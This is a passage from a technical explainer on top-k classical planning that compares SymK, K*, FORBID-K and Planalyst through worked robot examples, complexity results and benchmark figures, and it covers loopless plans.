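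By default, SymK removes actions and variables that are irrelevant to reaching the goal before it searches, in order to avoid uninteresting plans. This can undermine such a test. Suppose the robot could ring a bell to warn people before it enters room B. The bell doesn't affect where the ball ends up, so SymK would remove the action, and every plan would fail a test that requires a warning. The user might conclude that no acceptable plan exists, although the original task has one. SymK has options that keep irrelevant actions. They can slow the planner down, but they are worth using when testing plans for side effects or courtesies.

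Speck and colleagues also suggest restricting the reconstruction so that it builds only plans that meet a requirement, rather than rejecting finished plans. For example, if a rule forbids the robot to drop the ball in room A, the reconstruction can abandon a branch as soon as it reaches such a drop, so it never has to list the plans that contain it.

### Support for richer models

Some tests need information that is awkward to express in a basic planning task. A test for harm, for instance, depends on the circumstances in which an action hurts somebody. Symbolic search can handle models that include such information comparatively easily, because the image operation works with any correct transition relation. Many other planners depend on heuristics that their designers would have to adapt to each new feature.

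The current SymK supports two extensions that few other optimal planners do. The first is conditional effects, which occur only if a condition holds when the agent acts. Suppose a cat may be sleeping in room A, and dropping the ball there wakes it. Let c mean that the cat is in room A and w that it is awake. The relation for dropping the ball in room A then includes

w′ ↔ (w ∨ c),

so the cat is awake afterwards if it was awake before or if it was in the room. Without conditional effects, the model would need one version of the action for each case. The 2025 article by Speck and colleagues has a more serious example, in which a Mars rover transmits the data from all the rock samples it has collected. With n possible samples there are 2^n combinations, and each would need its own action.

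Conditional effects can also make transition relations very large. Speck and colleagues tested this by searching for a single optimal plan. In a simple elevator domain, symbolic forward search solved all 150 tasks, while explicit search without a heuristic solved 81. But in a domain with thousands of conditional effects per action, symbolic search solved 7 of 57 tasks and explicit search solved 19, because symbolic search tended to run out of memory while still building its data structures.

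The second extension is derived predicates, facts that follow from other facts by rules called axioms. In Speck's example, a rover can reach its own cell and any free cell next to a reachable one. A model could likewise define "somebody is in danger" once and use it in many actions. Before the search, SymK computes the set of ordinary states in which each derived predicate is true, and substitutes that set's BDD wherever the predicate occurs. The search then doesn't have to apply the axioms, and it can still run in both directions.

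A test could also compute such facts by going through a finished plan step by step. The model must include them if they affect what the agent can do, for example if the robot may not move while somebody is in danger.

State-dependent action costs would help rank plans by harm, since the same action may do more damage in one situation than another. Symbolic search can support them by splitting an action's relation according to cost. If an action costs 1 when y is false and 6 when y is true, the planner builds one relation for each case and treats them like two actions with fixed costs.

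In 2023, Speck still listed state-dependent action costs as a feature of SymK, together with oversubscription planning, in which the agent may leave some goals unmet. The maintainers have since dropped both from the main version because supporting everything in one code base took too much effort, but older versions with these features remain available. Users of the current version have to write a separate action for each possible cost, which quickly becomes impractical. For example, if a drone can fly between any two of 88 cells and the cost depends on the distance, a model with state-dependent costs needs 88 flight actions, one for each destination, while a model with fixed costs needs 7,656, one for each pair of start and destination.

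## How do the other top-k planners work?

SYM-K searches without the heuristic cost estimates that guide many ordinary optimal planners, but two older approaches, K* and FORBID-K, can use them. K* searches individual states and builds every plan from a lowest-cost route and detours off it. FORBID-K repeatedly calls an ordinary optimal planner, each time on a task that rules out the plans already found.

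### Plans as detours

K* begins with A*, the standard algorithm for finding a lowest-cost path with a heuristic. For each state it reaches, A* records the lowest cost found so far from the initial state, called g, and the last edge on the path with that cost. It always expands the state with the lowest f = g + h, where h is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. The recorded edges form a tree, and the tree's path from the initial state to the goal is a lowest-cost plan.

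Every other edge is a detour. Its extra cost, for an edge from state u to state v that costs c(u, v), is

δ(u, v) = g(u) + c(u, v) − g(v).

This is the extra cost of reaching v by this edge instead of through the tree. It is 0 for edges in the tree, and also for a detour whose route has the same cost as the tree's.

Now add up δ over all the edges of a plan. The value g of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. Only the plan's cost minus the goal's g remains, and therefore

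cost of a plan = cost of the cheapest plan + sum of its detour costs.

In the robot task, the tree runs from s0 to s1, s2 and s3, with g equal to 0, 1, 2 and 3. Two edges are left over:

- Dropping the ball in room A leads from s1 back to s0 and costs 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 extra.
- Lifting the ball again in room B leads from s3 back to s2 and costs 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 extra.

The plans must therefore cost 3, 5, 7 and so on. A list of detours is enough to identify a plan, because the tree fills in everything between them:

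| Detours | Plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | pick-up, move, drop | 3 |
| drop in A | pick-up, drop, pick-up, move, drop | 5 |
| lift in B | pick-up, move, drop, pick-up, drop | 5 |
| drop in A, drop in A | pick-up, drop, pick-up, drop, pick-up, move, drop | 7 |
| drop in A, lift in B | pick-up, drop, pick-up, move, drop, pick-up, drop | 7 |
| lift in B, lift in B | pick-up, move, drop, pick-up, drop, pick-up, drop | 7 |

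A lift in B followed by a drop in A is impossible, because the robot can't go back to room A.

### Listing the detours in order

Eppstein's algorithm produces such a table row by row, cheapest first. It builds each combination backwards from the goal, so it chooses a plan's last detour first. Lee, Katz and Sohrabi, in *On K∗ Search for Top-k Planning* (2023), describe a simple version in which each combination leads to at most three new ones:

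- replace the detour chosen most recently with the next-cheapest one that arrives at the same state;
- replace it with a detour that arrives at another state on the same tree path and costs at least as much;
- keep it and add another detour earlier in the plan.

None of these changes can lower the cost, so the algorithm keeps the combinations in a queue sorted by cost. It removes the lowest-cost combination, reports the corresponding plan and adds the new combinations to the queue. This is Dijkstra's algorithm again, but on a graph in which every node stands for a whole plan.

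In the robot task, the algorithm starts with no detours and then takes, say, the lift in B. From there it can replace the lift with a drop in A, at the same total cost of 5, or add a second lift, which brings the cost to 7. If it then replaces the second lift with a drop in A, it gets the plan with one lift and one drop. Every combination is generated exactly once, so the algorithm never has to check for duplicates.

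Eppstein's own version measures detours by the distance to the goal. K* uses the distance from the start instead, because A* already computes it during the search.

### Why K* alternates between two algorithms

Eppstein's algorithm needs a fully built graph, but Aljazzar and Leue, in *K∗*, run it while A* is still building the graph. According to the University of Konstanz's *K∗ (K Star)*, K* was part of Aljazzar's doctoral work in 2009 and was first used outside planning, to generate counterexamples in probabilistic model checking, which examines how likely a system is to behave in a certain way.

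Listing the plans in an unfinished graph may miss a lower-cost plan that runs through the unexplored part. Suppose the robot could also deliver the ball through a corridor at a cost of 4, but A* has explored only the doorway. Eppstein's algorithm would list a plan of cost 3 and then one of cost 5, missing the corridor plan.

K* can prevent this by using A*'s open list. Any plan through an unexplored part of the graph must pass through a state that A* has not yet expanded. If the heuristic is admissible, such a plan costs at least as much as the lowest f in the open list, so K* can safely report plans up to that cost. Here, the state that leads to the corridor has an f of at most 4, so K* may report the plan of cost 3 but must return to A* before reporting one of cost 5.

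K* therefore works in rounds:

1. Run A* until it has found the goal, and then until the explored graph has grown by a certain amount, such as 20%.
2. Update the detours with the edges that A* has discovered.
3. Run Eppstein's algorithm and report plans for as long as this is safe.
4. Stop if there are k plans, or if neither algorithm has anything left to explore. Otherwise return to A*.

Riabov and colleagues also ran Eppstein's algorithm on the complete graph, in a planner called TK. TK spends much of its time building states that are far from any low-cost plan. K* skips many of these states, and it expands each state only once unless it finds a lower-cost way to reach it.

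### The 2023 version

Lee and colleagues suspected that K* performed poorly in earlier planning experiments because of how people had implemented it. They changed three parts.

Eppstein's original algorithm is fast because it stores detours in several linked heaps, a kind of partly sorted tree. The heaps are hard to program, and Lee and colleagues knew of no open-source implementation that had the full structure, so they used sorted lists instead. Their version loses the theoretical guarantee on running time because inserting a detour into a long list takes longer. They saw no notable slowdown in practice, since each state in a planning task usually has few incoming edges compared with the size of the whole graph.

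**The switching strategy.** The original K* delays some plans that are already safe to report, because it first checks the new combinations that follow from each plan. Suppose a plan costs 5, one of the combinations that follow from it costs 7, and the lowest f in the open list is 6. The plan is safe to report, but the original K* waits because A* might later discover a detour that belongs among those combinations, after K* has passed the point where it should add it. The new version can instead restart Eppstein's algorithm after every round of A*, which repeats some of the listing but lets it report the plan of cost 5 immediately. Lee and colleagues also replaced the 20% rule with adjustable lower and upper limits on how far A* searches before it hands over. Another option is to hand over as soon as A* generates a goal state.

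**Goal states.** K* needs a single end point, so planners add a zero-cost "finish" action from every goal state to an artificial end state, where no further action is possible. The robot can still deliver the ball, lift it and deliver it again before finishing. Earlier K* planners also calculated the heuristic on the changed task, which could make the estimates less accurate. The 2023 version searches the changed task but calculates the heuristic on the original one. The estimates remain admissible because the finish action adds nothing to a plan's cost.

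The new version can also use more heuristics. Earlier K* planners required a consistent heuristic, one whose estimate never drops by more than the cost of the action taken. This excluded LM-cut, one of the most informative heuristics for optimal planning. With an inconsistent heuristic, A* may expand a state and only later find a cheaper way to reach it, which changes the detour costs. For example, if g(v) falls from 6 to 5 and g(u) stays the same, an edge from u to v that used to cost 2 extra now costs 3 extra. Lee and colleagues' version rebuilds the lists whenever this happens.

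### Merging symmetric states

K* can only be as fast as its A* search, and A* often repeats work on states that differ only in the names of objects. Katz and Lee remove much of this repetition in *K∗ Search over Orbit Space for Top-k Planning* (2023). They call two states symmetric if some renaming of interchangeable objects turns one into the other and leaves the actions, their costs and the goal unchanged. An orbit is a set of states that are symmetric to one another, and the search replaces each state with one representative of its orbit.

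Suppose a robot with one gripper can move freely between rooms A and B and has to take two identical balls to room B. There are 16 possible states. Merging the symmetric ones, which differ only in which ball is where, leaves ten. With ten balls, merging reduces the number from 12,288 to 42.

Ordinary optimal planners already used this idea, but they can lose plans as long as they keep one optimal plan, whereas top-k planning needs all of them. Picking up ball 1 and picking up ball 2 now lead to the same representative, so Katz and Lee keep the two actions as separate edges. One becomes part of the tree, and the other becomes a detour with a cost of 0. They prove that the paths to the goal in the merged graph match the plans of the original task one to one.

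The planner must still translate each path back, because the names may change along the way. Say the representative always gives the name "ball 1" to the ball in the gripper or, if the gripper is empty, to a ball that has already arrived. One path then looks like this:

| Step | Merged search | Real plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up ball 2 | pick up ball 2 |
| 2 | move to B | move to B |
| 3 | drop ball 1 | drop ball 2 |
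| 4 | move to A | move to A |
| 5 | pick up ball 2 | pick up ball 1 |
| 6 | move to B | move to B |
| 7 | drop ball 1 | drop ball 1 |

The robot couldn't carry out the actions in the middle column, since in step 3 it would have to drop a ball it isn't holding. The search swaps the two names after step 1 and swaps them back after step 5. The planner goes through the path from the beginning, keeps track of the swaps and undoes them in each action.

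Katz and Lee also had to change the "finish" action. Earlier planners filled in the artificial end state arbitrarily, for example with ball 1 in room A and ball 2 in room B. This broke the symmetry, because the balls were no longer interchangeable. The new version sets every variable in the end state to "undefined", so it treats all objects alike.

Finding the ideal representative of an orbit is computationally hard, so the planner uses a quick method that sometimes leaves two symmetric states separate. The planner then does some unnecessary work but loses no plans. The agent may also be unable to reach a representative from the initial state, and some heuristics seem to be less accurate for such states.

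### FORBID-K: solve, forbid and solve again

FORBID-K, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs no top-k search algorithm at all. In its basic form, it repeats three steps:

1. Find an optimal plan with an ordinary planner.
2. Rewrite the task so that this plan is invalid and every other plan remains valid at the same cost.
3. Solve the rewritten task.

Each round finds a lowest-cost plan among those that remain, so the plans appear in order of cost. If the planner proves that a rewritten task has no solution, the list is complete.

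The hard part is forbidding exactly one plan. The older replanning method that Riabov and colleagues tested creates a new task for each action in the plan, so a ten-action plan leads to ten new tasks. Katz and colleagues' rewriting produces only one task and, unlike the older method, rules out no other plans.

The new task has extra variables that record whether the agent is still following the forbidden plan. One is a flag that is on at the start, and the others record how many steps of the plan the agent has followed. The robot's lowest-cost plan has three actions, so the new task has five extra variables: the flag and one for each position from 0 to 3.

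The rewriting then replaces each action in the forbidden plan with copies for different situations:

- A *following* copy is available when the flag is on and the action is the next step of the forbidden plan. It moves the position forward by one.
- A *leaving* copy is available when the flag is on and the action is not the next step. It turns the flag off.
- A *free* copy is available when the flag is off, and it changes none of the extra variables.

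An action that doesn't occur in the forbidden plan needs only one version, which turns the flag off. No action can turn it back on. Finally, the new goal requires the original goal to hold and the flag to be off. In the robot task, this gives:

| Plan | What happens to the flag | Still valid? |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up, move, drop | It stays on throughout | no |
| pick-up, drop, pick-up, move, drop | It goes off when the robot drops the ball in room A | yes |
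| pick-up, move, drop, pick-up, drop | It goes off when the robot lifts the ball again | yes |

At most one copy of an action is available at any moment. Without this restriction, the same sequence of actions could count as several plans, and FORBID-K might return duplicates.

### Extra plans from reorderings and symmetries

In this basic form, finding 1,000 plans would take 1,000 planner calls, and the task would grow with every call. Katz and colleagues therefore derive further plans from each plan they find and forbid all of these plans at once.

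Reordering actions is one source of plans with equal cost. In one example, a robot with two grippers carries four balls to another room, two at a time. An optimal plan has 11 actions: four pick-ups, four drops and three moves. On each trip, the robot can pick up the two balls in either order and drop them in either order. The two trips contain four such pairs of actions, so one plan yields 2^4 = 16 plans of the same cost.

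Symmetry is the other source of additional plans. Swapping two balls, or the left and right grippers, turns one optimal plan into another. The balls can be assigned to the trips and grippers in 24 ways, and each assignment allows 16 orders, which gives 384 optimal plans. One planner call is enough to obtain them all.

FORBID-K stores such plans in a graph of the states they pass through. If two plans share a state, the graph also contains the plan that follows one of them up to that state and the other after it. When all the stored plans are optimal, every such mixture is optimal. Otherwise, a mixture may have a higher cost than either original plan. Suppose a task has two stages, each with one action that costs 1 and another that costs 2. The two plans of cost 3 can combine into a plan of cost 4. FORBID-K sets these higher-cost mixtures aside until the planner reaches their cost in a later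 round.

The rewriting forbids the whole graph at once by using one position variable for each state in the graph instead of one for each step of a single plan. The flag stays on as long as the agent follows a path in the graph.

This helps only if the task has interchangeable objects or actions that can be reordered. Katz and colleagues report that in several application models, including the one for malware detection, each call typically yielded a single plan.

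### Newer algorithms

Many optimal planners also use partial order reduction, which skips some orders of actions that don't affect one another. Katz and Lee point out that, unlike merging symmetric states, it removes some paths to the goal, so a top-k planner can't simply adopt it. It suits tasks where the user doesn't want every reordering. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) adapts it to tasks where only some orders matter. IBM's K* Python package, available on PyPI, offers symmetry merging and partial order reduction, separately or together.

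A master's thesis from Aalborg University, *Top-k Non Operator-Group Dominated Plans Using Symbolic Search* (2026), uses symbolic search for a variant of top-k planning that excludes plans that only reorder another plan's actions or add unnecessary ones. An existing method for this variant calls an optimal planner repeatedly, much as FORBID-K does. Both of these newer works change which plans belong on the list. For the original problem, Abdelwahed and colleagues still list TK*, FORBID-K and SymK in their 2026 overview of top-k planners.

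All the planners described here work on classical tasks. They don't directly support numeric planning, in which a quantity such as fuel can take any value, or hierarchical planning, in which the model specifies how to break large jobs into smaller ones. A user could still describe fuel as a variable with, say, 11 levels, but would lose some precision.

### What each method needs

| | K* (2023 versions) | FORBID-K | SYM-K |
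|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | any admissible one | whatever its optimal planner uses | none |
| What fills the memory | explored states and edges | the current search, on a growing task | BDDs |
| Searches | one, with interruptions | one per batch of plans | one |
| What helps most | an accurate heuristic; symmetries in the orbit-space version | many reorderings and symmetries | sets of states with small BDDs |

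In the 2018 experiments by Katz and colleagues, most failed K* runs ran out of memory, while most failed FORBID-K runs ran out of time. FORBID-K starts a new search in every round, so it doesn't have to keep all the states from earlier rounds. K* has to keep the states and the edges between them, because any edge may later serve as a detour.

A user who tests plans one by one rarely knows in advance how many the test will reject. Like SYM-K, the other two algorithms don't need k in advance. FORBID-K can add another round, and K* can return to A*. But each round makes FORBID-K's task larger, so further plans take more and more computation. And in 2018, K* found all its plans at almost the same time, so stopping early would have saved little.

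Branch and bound, another method that Riabov and colleagues tried, does depend on k. It extends partial plans and discards those that already cost at least as much as the k-th best complete plan, so it can't discard anything this way until it has found k plans. If the user later asks for more plans, the search may have already discarded the partial plans that lead to them.

The software may also require the number of plans in advance, even if the algorithm doesn't. SymK's plan selector avoids this, but the examples for IBM's K* package set the number at the start. If none of those plans passed the user's test, the user would have to run the planner again with a larger number. A user who started with ten plans and doubled the number each time would pass 1,000 on the eighth run.

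## How hard is top-k planning, and how far do the planners scale?

In benchmark experiments, the best top-k planners perform almost as well at k = 1000 as at k = 1, and most of their failures occur before they find even one plan. In theory, finding k plans can be much harder than finding one if the plans are short and k is very large.

### Complexity

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input in the worst case. It mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, so Speck and colleagues framed top-k planning as the question of whether a task has at least k plans with at most ℓ actions. With k = 1, this is the older question of whether a task has any such plan. How hard these questions are depends on whether ℓ can be any number or has to stay below some polynomial in the size of the task, such as its square.

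| Question | Any ℓ | Polynomial ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a plan? | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Are there at least k plans? | PSPACE-complete | PP-hard |
| How many plans are there? | #PSPACE-complete | #P-complete |

The names stand for classes of problems:

- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
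- PP contains the questions of whether most of the possible runs of a fast, coin-flipping program end in "yes".
- #P contains the problems of counting how many of those runs end in "yes", and #PSPACE contains the same problems for programs limited by memory instead of time.

A problem is hard for a class if one can translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

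Deciding whether a short plan exists is in NP, because a computer can quickly check a proposed plan action by action. A long plan may take too long to check. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs has a compact description, but its shortest solution takes more than a billion moves.

Finding k short plans can be harder than finding one because it can require counting solutions. Suppose an agent sets 30 switches one after another, each to true or false, and a fixed series of actions then checks whether the combination satisfies a logical formula. Each combination that satisfies the formula gives exactly one plan. A single such combination proves that a plan exists, but proving that there are at least 536,870,913 plans requires proving that more than half of the 2^30 combinations satisfy the formula, and nobody knows a short proof for that in general. Speck and colleagues use a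 more general translation, in which each successful run of a program corresponds to one plan.

They conclude that the question for k short plans is very probably not in NP. Toda proved that a computer with instant answers to PP questions could quickly solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly difficult classes built on NP. If the top-k question were in NP, the hierarchy would collapse to a low level, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

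The result depends on allowing k to be enormous. If k is polynomial in the size of the task, a list of k different short plans is still a short proof, and the question stays in NP. The theoretical gap therefore matters little to a user who wants 50 or 1,000 plans.

The gap disappears when ℓ has no polynomial limit, because finding one long plan is already so hard in the worst case that counting up to k doesn't move the problem into a higher complexity class. A task may then have so many plans that their number doesn't fit in polynomial memory, but the computer only has to compare that number with k. If k has 20 binary digits, any number with 21 or more is larger, so the computer can stop reading at the 21st digit.

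### k-coverage and the first comparisons

Worst-case results are a poor guide to typical tasks, so researchers also run planners on tasks from past International Planning Competitions. Katz and colleagues introduced k-coverage to measure how well top-k planners do. A planner scores one point for each task where, within the time and memory limits, it either finds k cheapest plans or finds fewer and proves that no others exist.

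A planner can stop as soon as it has found k plans, but to prove that only 300 exist, it has to rule out any others. Such proofs are rare in the benchmarks. In the 2020 experiment by Speck and colleagues, all the planners together proved for only 41 of 2,242 tasks that fewer than 10,000 plans exist.

In 2018, Katz and colleagues compared two planners on 1,667 tasks, allowing 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory per task. K* lists plans as detours from a cheapest one, while FORBID-K repeatedly calls an ordinary planner. The best version of FORBID-K solved 927 tasks for k = 10, 574 for k = 1,000 and 423 for k = 10,000. K* solved about 452 regardless of k, so it solved more tasks than FORBID-K only when k was above 4,320.

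The totals combine domains (families of similar tasks) with very different results. In the gripper domain, where a robot carries interchangeable balls, FORBID-K solved all 20 tasks even for k = 10,000, usually with a single planner call. In a block-stacking domain, it solved 27 tasks for k = 10, 16 for k = 100 (after 78 calls on average) and none for k = 1,000. K* solved 6 tasks in the first domain and 18 in the second. On models from real applications, with k = 10,000, it solved all tasks in every domain except risk management, where it solved 133 of 200.

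### The 2020 experiment

Speck and colleagues then compared SYM-K, which searches with sets of states, with both older planners. They used 73 domains and allowed 30 minutes and 4 GB per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved by SYM-K with bidirectional search and by the version of FORBID-K that scaled best:

| | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYM-K | 1,293 | 1,282 | 1,232 |
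| FORBID-K | 1,280 | 1,020 | 503 |

When k rose from 1 to 10,000, the number of tasks SYM-K solved fell by less than 5%, while the number FORBID-K solved fell by more than 60%. SYM-K was clearly ahead from k = 2. In 52 of the 73 domains, it solved as many tasks when it had to find 10,000 plans as when it had to find one.

For k = 10,000, SYM-K solved more tasks than FORBID-K in 60 domains. FORBID-K solved more in five: airport ground traffic (26 tasks against 21), making sandwiches for children (6 against 1), building city roads (18 against 15), moving crates between depots (7 against 5) and one of two greenhouse-logistics sets (8 against 7). The better planner in a domain can also change with k. In one elevator domain, FORBID-K solved 142 tasks and SYM-K 116 for k = 1, but for k = 10,000 FORBID-K solved 36 and SYM-K 114.

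A high k-coverage doesn't mean the plans are worth having. In another elevator domain, passengers can get in and out at no cost. For its first task, SYM-K's 10,000 plans range from 14 to 20,012 actions, and both the shortest and the longest cost 42.

The weak point of this experiment is that Speck and colleagues ran K* only with a blind heuristic, which gives the search no useful guidance. With it, K* solved about as many tasks as FORBID-K for large k. They used a blind heuristic because existing K* planners needed a consistent heuristic, and no modern consistent heuristic supported conditional effects, which some of the tasks contain. They reported that on tasks without such effects, a good heuristic changed the coverage of K* by less than 2%. This is consistent with the 2018 figures, in which the iPDB heuristic, which uses stored solutions to simplified versions of the task, raised the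 number of solved tasks from 424 to 452 out of 1,667. So the missing heuristic alone can't explain why K* did so much worse.

### The case for K*

Lee and colleagues wrote that the earlier experiments "severely underrate" K*. They tested their 2023 version on 1,827 tasks from 65 domains, with 30 minutes and 8 GB per task and k = 1,000. Their results make it possible to separate the effects of several changes:

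| Planner | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Old K* program, iPDB | 670 |
| New K* program, iPDB | 805 |
| The same, with the heuristic calculated on the original task | 852 |
| The same, with the LM-cut heuristic instead of iPDB | 921 |
| SymK | 892 |
| FORBID-K | 633 |

The new K* implementation solved 135 more tasks than the old one with the same heuristic, which supports the suspicion that K*'s earlier results were poor because of how it was implemented. Calculating the heuristic on the original task added 47 solved tasks. Switching to the LM-cut heuristic added another 69, and K* then solved more tasks than SymK.

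The lead was narrow, and SymK still did better in more domains, 28 against 24. The lead may also be partly due to Lee and colleagues' decision to switch off h², a preprocessing step that helps rule out impossible states. They switched it off for every planner, but this may have reduced SymK's performance more because SymK also searches backwards.

The orbit-space version of K*, which merges symmetric states, has a much clearer lead. Katz and Lee tested it on the same number of tasks, with the same limits and again with k = 1,000. With LM-cut, it solved 1,022 tasks, compared with 933 for K* without merging, 892 for SymK and 652 for FORBID-K. It did better than SymK in 32 domains and worse in 20.

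The heuristic was essential to this result. With a blind heuristic, even the orbit-space version solved only 695 tasks, almost 200 fewer than SymK, which also searches without guidance. Without guidance, searching with sets of states solved more of these tasks than searching state by state.

Katz and Lee also varied k. FORBID-K solved the most tasks when only one plan was required, 1,056 against 1,036 for orbit-space K*, because its underlying planner also uses partial order reduction. Orbit-space K* solved the most from k = 5 onwards. It solved only 14 fewer tasks at k = 1,000 than at k = 1, so if it can find one plan for a task, it can nearly always find a thousand.

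Time limits also matter when someone is waiting for the plans. LM-cut is slow to compute but guides the search well, and the number of tasks solved with it kept rising throughout the 30 minutes. With iPDB, orbit-space K* solved 922 of its eventual 932 tasks in under 400 seconds. It was briefly ahead of the LM-cut version, between 100 and 150 seconds, by at most six tasks.

### Which planner leads now?

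The four experiments give different answers:

| Experiment | k | FORBID-K | K* | SymK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, 2018 | 10,000 | 423 | 452 | not yet available |
| Speck and colleagues, 2020 | 10,000 | 503 | similar to FORBID-K | 1,232 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | 1,000 | 633 | 921 | 892 |
| Katz and Lee, 2023 | 1,000 | 652 | 1,022 | 892 |

The numbers are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the tasks, memory limits and values of k differ. In every row, the leading planner is one the researchers built themselves. Each group knows best how to set up its own program, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

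The closest thing to one is in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025). Speck is the main developer of SymK, yet K* did better in this experiment. The researchers gave the planners 1,094 tasks in which every action costs 1, with 30 minutes and 6 GiB of memory for each task. The planners had to find all plans up to a certain length, rather than a fixed number of plans. The length limits ranged from the length of the best plan known beforehand to 1.5 times that length.

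The orbit-space version of K* with LM-cut solved more tasks than SymK at all six limits. It solved 351 tasks to SymK's 309 at the shortest limit, and 112 to 91 at the longest. SymK was ahead in three of 31 domains at the shortest limit and in none at the longest. The problem tested is not quite top-k planning, but it places similar demands on a planner, and it is hard to attribute the result to a bias towards K*.

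Abdelwahed and colleagues still called SymK "the state-of-the-art top-k planner" in February 2026, when explaining why they had used it for their goal-recognition tests. This is weak evidence about which planner is best, because they relied on the 2020 paper and didn't compare planners themselves. Katz and Lee had also found orbit-space K* ahead even for five plans, the number that the goal-recognition tests needed per goal. *Behaviour Planning* (2024), on finding plans that differ from one another, compares FORBID-K with SymK and again reports that FORBID-K solves fewer tasks as the number of plans grows, but this doesn't help decide between SymK and K*.

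On present evidence, orbit-space K* with LM-cut is the best first choice for finding more than a handful of plans on ordinary tasks. FORBID-K is slightly better for finding fewer than five. SymK is safer for models with conditional effects or derived predicates. The 2025 experiment left out both features, and the 2020 experiment left out tasks with axioms because FORBID-K couldn't handle them. No planner is best on every task, so anyone with many similar tasks should probably try both SymK and K* on a few of them first.

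### Counting plans without listing them

Finding all plans soon becomes impossible as the length limit rises. In the 2025 experiment, among tasks whose plans at least one method could count, the median number of plans was over 100 at the shortest limit. At 1.5 times that limit, the median was over a million and the maximum was above 10^21. A planner that listed a million plans per second would need about 32 million years to list 10^21 plans.

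Speck and colleagues therefore built Planalyst, a tool that counts plans without listing them. It works in three steps:

1. It translates the task and a length limit ℓ into a logical formula. The formula has a variable for every fact and every action at every step, and it allows at most one action per step. If a plan has fewer than ℓ actions, the unused steps must come at the end, so each plan corresponds to exactly one way of making the formula true.
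2. It converts the formula into a form known as d-DNNF. Here the alternatives joined by "or" never overlap, and the parts joined by "and" share no variables.
3. It works through this form from the bottom up, adding the counts at each "or" and multiplying them at each "and".

For example, if a task has two independent parts with 1,000 solutions each and a fixed order between them, Planalyst can multiply 1,000 by 1,000 instead of producing a million plans. Converting the formula takes most of the work because the result can become very large, but counting is fast after that.

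At the shortest limit, Planalyst counted the plans of 335 tasks, slightly fewer than K*. It did best at every longer limit, and at 1.5 times the length it solved 170 tasks while K* solved 112. In one domain, about preparing to watch a film, it solved all 30 tasks at both the shortest and longest limits, while K* and SymK solved two at the shortest and none at the longest. It did badly in some other domains, partly because the translation into a formula was too large or failed. According to Speck and colleagues, Planalyst starts to outperform the other methods at roughly 10 million plans.

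Counting can also help predict what share of plans will pass in generate and test, which nobody knows beforehand. If the test can be written as a logical condition on a plan's actions and states, Planalyst can count the plans that meet it and divide by the total. For example, the robot task has three plans of at most five actions, and the robot puts the ball down in room A in one of them, so the share that meets that condition is one third. If only a person or a separate program can apply the test, Planalyst can draw plans uniformly at random, and the share of the sample that passes is an estimate. But both figures cover all plans up to the length limit, and the top k plans may pass much less often.

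A user may not need to count the plans. Speck and colleagues also define facets, which are actions that occur in some of the plans within the limit but not in all of them. In the journey from the airport, taking the train is a facet because two of the three routes include it. A user who rules out the train is left with the taxi, without reading a list of routes. Deciding whether an action is a facet is NP-complete for plans of polynomial length, which makes it as hard as finding one plan and probably much easier than counting them all. When there are millions of plans, making a few such choices may help a user more than reading the first thousand.

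## What if the k cheapest plans are nearly all the same?

A long list of plans may contain few real alternatives. In the robot task, every plan except the cheapest only adds rounds of picking the ball up and putting it down. For each n, there are n + 1 plans with n extra rounds, each costing 3 + 2n. The ten cheapest plans are therefore one useful plan and nine padded copies of it. Raising k doesn't help, since the thousandth plan has 44 extra rounds and costs 91.

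Zero-cost actions make the problem worse. For one elevator task, SYM-K found 10,000 equally cheap plans that ranged from 14 to 20,012 actions. The difference is exactly 9,999 pairs of actions, as one would expect if each plan after the first had a passenger get in and out once more. Speck and colleagues describe the extra plans in this domain the same way.

Plans can also be nearly identical without any padding. *Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea, 2020) gives an example with four packages, two cities, three trucks and an airplane. The cheapest plans have 20 actions, and there are 6,602,112 of them. They differ only in the order of their actions and in which of the second city's two trucks they use. Half use each truck, so a top-k planner could correctly return three million plans that all use the same one.

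### Plans without loops

A plan has a loop if it visits some state more than once. *Loopless Top-K Planning* (von Tschammer, Mattmüller and Speck, 2022) defines a version of top-k planning that excludes such plans. The planner must return k loopless plans, or all of them if there are fewer than k, and no loopless plan it leaves out may be cheaper than one it returns. Every task has finitely many loopless plans, because a loopless plan visits each state at most once.

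The obvious way to find loopless plans is to generate and test. SYM-K-GNT runs SYM-K without a limit on the number of plans, discards those with loops and stops when it has kept k. It is sound, because SYM-K produces plans in order of cost, but it isn't complete. Suppose a traveller can take a train at cost 1, take a taxi at cost 2, or wait at cost 0, which changes nothing in the model. The only loopless plans are to take the train and to take the taxi. But a plan can include any number of waits before the train, so SYM-K keeps producing plans of cost 1 and never reaches the taxi. If the user wants two loopless plans, SYM-K-GNT runs forever.

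SYM-K-LL builds the restriction into the planner instead. The forward search stays the same, but when SYM-K-LL reconstructs a plan backwards from the goal, it keeps track of the states on the current path and never returns to them. In the robot task, the reconstruction at cost 5 starts at s3 and goes back to s2. From there it can't return to s3, so it continues to s1 and s0. Two units of cost are still left over at s0, but its only predecessor is s1, which is already on the path, so the branch ends without a plan. Such dead ends are a drawback of the method, since in ordinary SYM-K every branch leads to at least one plan.

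SYM-K-LL also needs a new stopping rule, because it could otherwise keep searching through plans with loops after finding every loopless one. If the task has N states, a loopless plan has at most N − 1 actions, so it costs at most N − 1 times the highest action cost. SYM-K-LL can stop once it has passed that limit. However, N is usually enormous, and von Tschammer and colleagues consider the limit only of theoretical interest. A user who asks for more loopless plans than exist may therefore wait a very long time for proof that there are no more.

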